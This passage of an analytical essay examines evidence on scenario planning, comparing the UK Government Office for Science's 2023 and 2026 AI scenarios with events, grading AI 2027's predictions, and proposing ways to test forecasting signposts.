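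There was no control group because the agencies wanted every expert's advice, so we don't know how many answers would have changed after a day of discussion without scenarios. The questionnaire at the federal agency also showed which options were more flexible, which may have influenced the experts' answers. The significance test treats the 351 answers as independent, although 27 people gave 13 each, so the result may be less certain than it looks.

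More flexibility is not always better. Civil engineers had rated much of America's transport infrastructure as poor or mediocre, so committing to specific projects immediately might have been the right choice. Because the plans cover 30 years, no one can tell until the 2040s which experts changed their minds for the better.

### From judgement to decisions

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) comes closer to testing decisions. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of an option changes. For example, a plan that saves 90 of 100 jobs sounds better than one that loses ten. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. This comparison is useful because an organisation that rejects scenarios will usually use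 some other tool. But Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. Such ratings are weaker evidence than better outcomes would be.

Evidence from real organisations is even scarcer. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review by researchers at RAND and RAND Europe, covers 52 works that evaluate scenarios or how organisations use them. Only one, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), concretely measured the effect on an organisation's performance. It found that British water suppliers and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, strong firms may simply be more likely to do scenario planning.

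The review found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that people often claim for scenarios. Some of the studies it covers found that participants learned something. In one, people who took part in a scenario project rated their own strategic conversation skills more highly afterwards. In another, managers and stakeholders of a California water agency came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. These studies measured what people thought, not whether their organisations later did better.

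The review's findings are more discouraging for governments. A company's board can commission scenarios and act on them, but a public exercise often has no single client, and departments work separately and under short-term pressure. The review also cites Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), who found that managers may reject scenarios that contain a threat they have no workable response to. Take-Off could easily be such a scenario for a medium-sized country, so the officials who most need to think about it may be tempted to dismiss it.

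Supporters often rely on success stories instead. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the team behind the freight workshops, describes how a scenario of a deregulated, globalised market convinced the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The team calls such examples anecdotal and says there is almost no evidence on executives' judgement. The UPS story shows that a scenario can change a decision, but not whether UPS would have decided differently with another method or how many firms made worse decisions because of a persuasive scenario.

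A simulation could avoid the long wait for results. Researchers could put 40 teams of officials in charge of the invented regulator, have half plan with scenarios and half with ordinary forecasts, then run every plan through the same simulated futures and compare the backlogs. This would measure outcomes instead of opinions, though the test would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

### The British scenarios against events

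Scenario sets often miss surprises, according to the European Environment Agency's review. It cites an American commission that in 1999 examined 20 scenario studies of national security and found that they mostly extrapolated existing concerns. In a separate comparison of 22 scenario studies, only half included a sudden break with the past, and none of the studies based on formal models did.

For AI, the best available check is the Government Office for Science's 2023 set of scenarios, because the office revised it in 2026 and published its reasons. The least dramatic 2023 scenario was AI Disappoints. Its replacement, Slow Burn, has the same capability score of 1 but describes a very different 2030.

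| | AI Disappoints (2023) | Slow Burn (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video | Outperforms experts in software engineering and writes nearly all code |
| Market fall | 2025, with a brief financial crisis | 2028, with a temporary drag on growth |
| Main obstacles to use | Inaccurate systems, old data structures, lack of skills | Reliability, legal liability, public opposition, slow organisations |
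| Jobs | Most unaffected | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles, but much office work has changed |

In the AI Disappoints scenario, delays to several prominent AI systems caused an "AI bust" in 2025, with investors pulling out and many start-ups failing. The Government Office for Science reports in the new edition that the largest technology companies instead more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. It rewrote the scenario to reflect that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

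The office never predicted the bust. Its first edition warned that parts of the scenarios might soon become dated, and the same set included far more capable AI. The office was also right to revise the set. But AI Disappoints was supposed to be plausible for 2030, and it lasted less than three years. A department that used it in 2024 to check whether a policy would work if AI stayed weak was preparing for a future that had been dropped by 2026. The revision also kept the market fall but moved it three years later. A scenario team can make that change without recording a miss, whereas a forecaster who had predicted a crash in 2025 would have one on her record.

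The office made some changes to fix problems in the original set rather than to respond to events. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the original scores combined widespread job losses with only moderate use of AI. The office raised the score for use from 3 to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI to displace that many workers. It also merged two scenarios because they overlapped.

The more favourable 2026 scenario, Augmented Growth, has an economic boom, many new jobs and mostly secure AI. The 2023 team deliberately left out largely benign futures because it was describing a world without new British policies, and most of the experts it consulted thought policy was needed to manage the risks and secure the benefits. The 2026 team also assumed no new British policies, so including Augmented Growth was a change in editorial approach. The range of futures in a set therefore depends partly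 on what its writers want officials to worry about.

Making the scenarios negative may affect what people conclude. The office held workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the 2023 scenarios. They put safety first and found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. The facilitators explained that the scenarios were negative by design, but the participants had still spent much of their time on five negative scenarios. The freight experts' answers shifted after a single morning with one scenario, so some of the public's caution may have come from the scenarios themselves.

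### A mathematical proof and the lowest capability outcome

Events also tested the 2026 edition within five months. At the lowest point on its capability scale for 2030, AI supports scientific discoveries but cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

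A defender of the scale could point out that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof, whereas an experiment in biology may take months and still give an ambiguous result. The office warned that gains in mathematics and coding might not carry over to work that is harder to check, such as forming hypotheses or designing experiments. In Slow Burn, AI already outperforms experts in "verifiable domains", where a computer can check the answers.

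The defence only partly succeeds. The wording of the lowest outcome makes no exception for mathematics, and proving a 35-year-old conjecture is a breakthrough by any ordinary standard. Slow Burn's examples of verifiable domains are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. Mathematics appears in the equivalent list for the middle trajectory, where AI progress continues at its present rate. So at least in mathematics, AI passed the lowest outcome for 2030 more than three years early.

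The proof does not refute the rest of Slow Burn. AI could still be poor at negotiating, setting goals and running a laboratory in 2030, and employers could still hold back from using it because of legal liability. The scenario's limited job losses depend much more on those conditions than on AI's ability in pure mathematics. The office could repair the scale by saying that AI cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs in fields where results are slow or difficult to check. But this is a narrower claim, and officials should ask what evidence would refute it.

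The lowest outcome on a capability scale is the easiest to test early, because events can rule it out years before the target date. If the lowest outcome for 2030 is that AI still hasn't proved a major theorem, the first such proof rules it out, even if progress slows in 2028. Events can't rule out the highest outcome early in the same way, because AI that doesn't outperform experts at nearly all tasks in 2027 might still do so by 2030.

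AI has overtaken at least part of the lowest outcome in three exercises: both British sets and the OECD's, whose stalled scenario has AI in 2030 managing software tasks of only about four hours. All three exercises come from the same few years of rapid progress, so these failures aren't independent. They still suggest that planners have set their minimums too low, perhaps because a set looks balanced when it includes a future in which little happens. A team writing new scenarios should start by checking that AI in its slowest future can do more than the best models can today.

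### The record of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a research group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. Unlike the British sets, it describes one path in detail. A fictional company automates coding early in 2027, and its AI systems then speed up research until they become superintelligent later that year. The scenario includes dated, numerical predictions so that people can check them.

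The AI Futures Project graded the first batch of its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantitative prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would stretch to about 32, and the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

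| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions also held up. AI agents that could book a trip appeared but struggled to attract many users, while specialised coding agents spread quickly. Some of these predictions were easy to make, and the group concedes that one long passage about how developers train models was already true when it was published.

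The 65% figure depends on several choices. The group averaged by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group considers less important. On one measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the grade also depends on which version of the prediction is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the group's originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central forecast from the model behind the scenario.

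An outside scorecard, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, sorted 53 predictions into six groups: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. Its headline figure is that 51% were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share falls to 26% if only confirmed predictions count, and rises to 87% if the emerging and not yet testable ones are left out. The 26% figure is the only one that counts only settled results as successes, because "on track" means the predicted event has not happened yet. However, it also counts predictions that can't be tested yet against the scenario.

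Ordinary forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked for numerical forecasts for the end of 2025. Respondents expected a top score of 88% on the same coding test, but the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half, according to the AI Futures Project's review. Writing a detailed story apparently did not make the scenario's authors much worse at forecasting 2025. However, the comparison covers only a few numbers, and the respondents may have shared many of the authors' views.

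The authors' own timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's task lengths had grown faster than the team expected. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had concluded that relying on task length had huge weaknesses, since nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any length does. It added estimates based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on company revenue.

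The largest revision came in November, after METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate to calculate that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Before November, even the one who expected the fastest progress had given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

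So events were behind the scenario in early 2026 but, on one important measure, ahead of it by November. If the speed-up were only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, AI would be adding only about a quarter to the pace of progress, and events would probably not be ahead of the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that many people should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had already described their internal pace.

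AI 2027's record is encouraging about dated predictions but less so about early warning. Its authors could tell which parts of their story were running late, and readers could dispute their assessment. The British office cannot calculate anything similar for its scenarios. But AI 2027 centred on AI-driven acceleration, and its authors still called the arrival of that acceleration very unexpected. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, yet when the authors later did their first review, they judged that AI's contribution to research was behind schedule. They knew what to watch for, but the best data were inside a company.

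### Why scenario sets are hard to test

A scenario set can be so broad that no outcome would count against it. If 2030 brings modest job losses, strong open models and a cyberattack, the Government Office for Science can find each of them somewhere in its five scenarios. To know whether that is impressive, one has to ask how often a carelessly written set would have done as well:

strength of evidence = P(outcome covered | good method) / P(outcome covered | poor method)

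A set of scenarios that includes the actual outcome is stronger evidence for the method if the set also rules a lot out. If a poor method would include the outcome 90% of the time, success can favour the good method by at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. In the Polyscene test, a random choice would have included all three wars only about 2% of the time, so success could have favoured the method by as much as 50 to 1 if the researchers had not already known what happened.

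Even a precise set can be tested only once, because there will be only one 2030. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. A team that considers Take-Off 10% likely will see it happen or not, and neither result will show whether 10% was a good estimate. Sarma and colleagues identify the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses in predicting AGI. They want researchers who are independent of the organisations being forecast to compare influential models with outcomes as evidence arrives.

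Forecasts can also change what they predict, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. A warning can defeat itself. Suppose that a backlog would follow 80% of the regulator's warnings if nobody acted, but parliament acts on three warnings out of four and so reduces the chance to 20%. The share of warnings that a backlog follows is then:

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

The warnings are useful because parliament acts on them, but a critic could say that they are wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Scoring only the warnings that parliament ignored would give the correct figure, 80%, if parliament ignored warnings at random. But it probably ignores the least convincing ones, so scoring only those would make the regulator look worse than it is.

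A prediction can also help make itself come true. Sarma and colleagues observe that models of rapid AI progress increasingly shape investment. If a forecast that AGI is close persuades investors to pay for more data centres, AGI may arrive sooner. Pessimism can work the same way. In AI Disappoints, the Government Office for Science asks whether slower progress might reduce investment and slow progress further. A government that sees another country preparing for an arms race may start one itself.

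Conditional predictions deal with part of this problem. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would leave their forecast untested rather than wrong. The British scenarios assume no new UK policy, but the 2023 edition calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Nobody is therefore likely to be able to test the British parts of those scenarios.

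### What a fair test of signposts would record

A signpost has a date and a definition, so it is easier to test than a whole scenario. None of the experiments above tested one. The people running a test would have to write down most of the information before anything happened. The invented regulator's record for one signpost might look like this:

| When | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
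| In advance | Signpost and deadline | A free model matches the best closed model within six months of its release, by the end of 2028 |
| In advance | Who decides whether it has appeared | An outside panel |
| In advance | Its chance in each scenario | 80, 60, 30 and 10% |
| In advance | Development it warns of | More than ten models a year arrive |
| In advance | Planned response | Switch to inspecting a sample |
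| As it happens | Signpost appears | March 2028 |
| As it happens | Staff accept that it is real | June 2028 |
| As it happens | Director decides | July 2028 |
| As it happens | Response takes effect | April 2029 |
| As it happens | Development arrives | September 2029 |

The lead time was 18 months and the response took 13, so the warning was early enough to be useful, with five months to spare. If a slower parliament had stretched the response to 20 months, the signpost would have been correct but too late to be useful. Both cases would count as successes in a record of only the signpost and the eventual outcome.

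The staff also need to record failures, including developments that no signpost warned of. Suppose the regulator follows 20 signposts and eight appear. Five of the eight are followed by the development they warn of, and in three of those cases the regulator has its response ready in time. Four other serious developments arrive without warning. An account of only the five correct warnings would leave out the three false alarms and the six developments, out of nine, for which the regulator was not ready.

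Teams should also publish their scoring rules in advance. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, states what evidence would reverse each verdict. It found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. If a team later corrects a definition or a graph, it should keep the original and report the score under both versions, as the AI Futures Project did with its graph.

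One organisation will rarely have enough signposts to show whether they predict better than chance. If signposts are right 70% of the time, a researcher would need about 40 independent ones for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from the 50% expected by chance. Signposts with a common cause provide less evidence, so more would be needed, and several regulators would have to pool their records to get enough.

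The most useful test would also compare the method with ordinary forecasting. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of similar public bodies to use scenarios and signposts, and give the other half ordinary forecasts and the same amount of staff time. After several years, an outside team could compare how quickly each half noticed important changes, how often it reacted to false alarms and whether its responses were ready in time. If the two halves did equally well, the method would have shown no advantage over ordinary forecasts.
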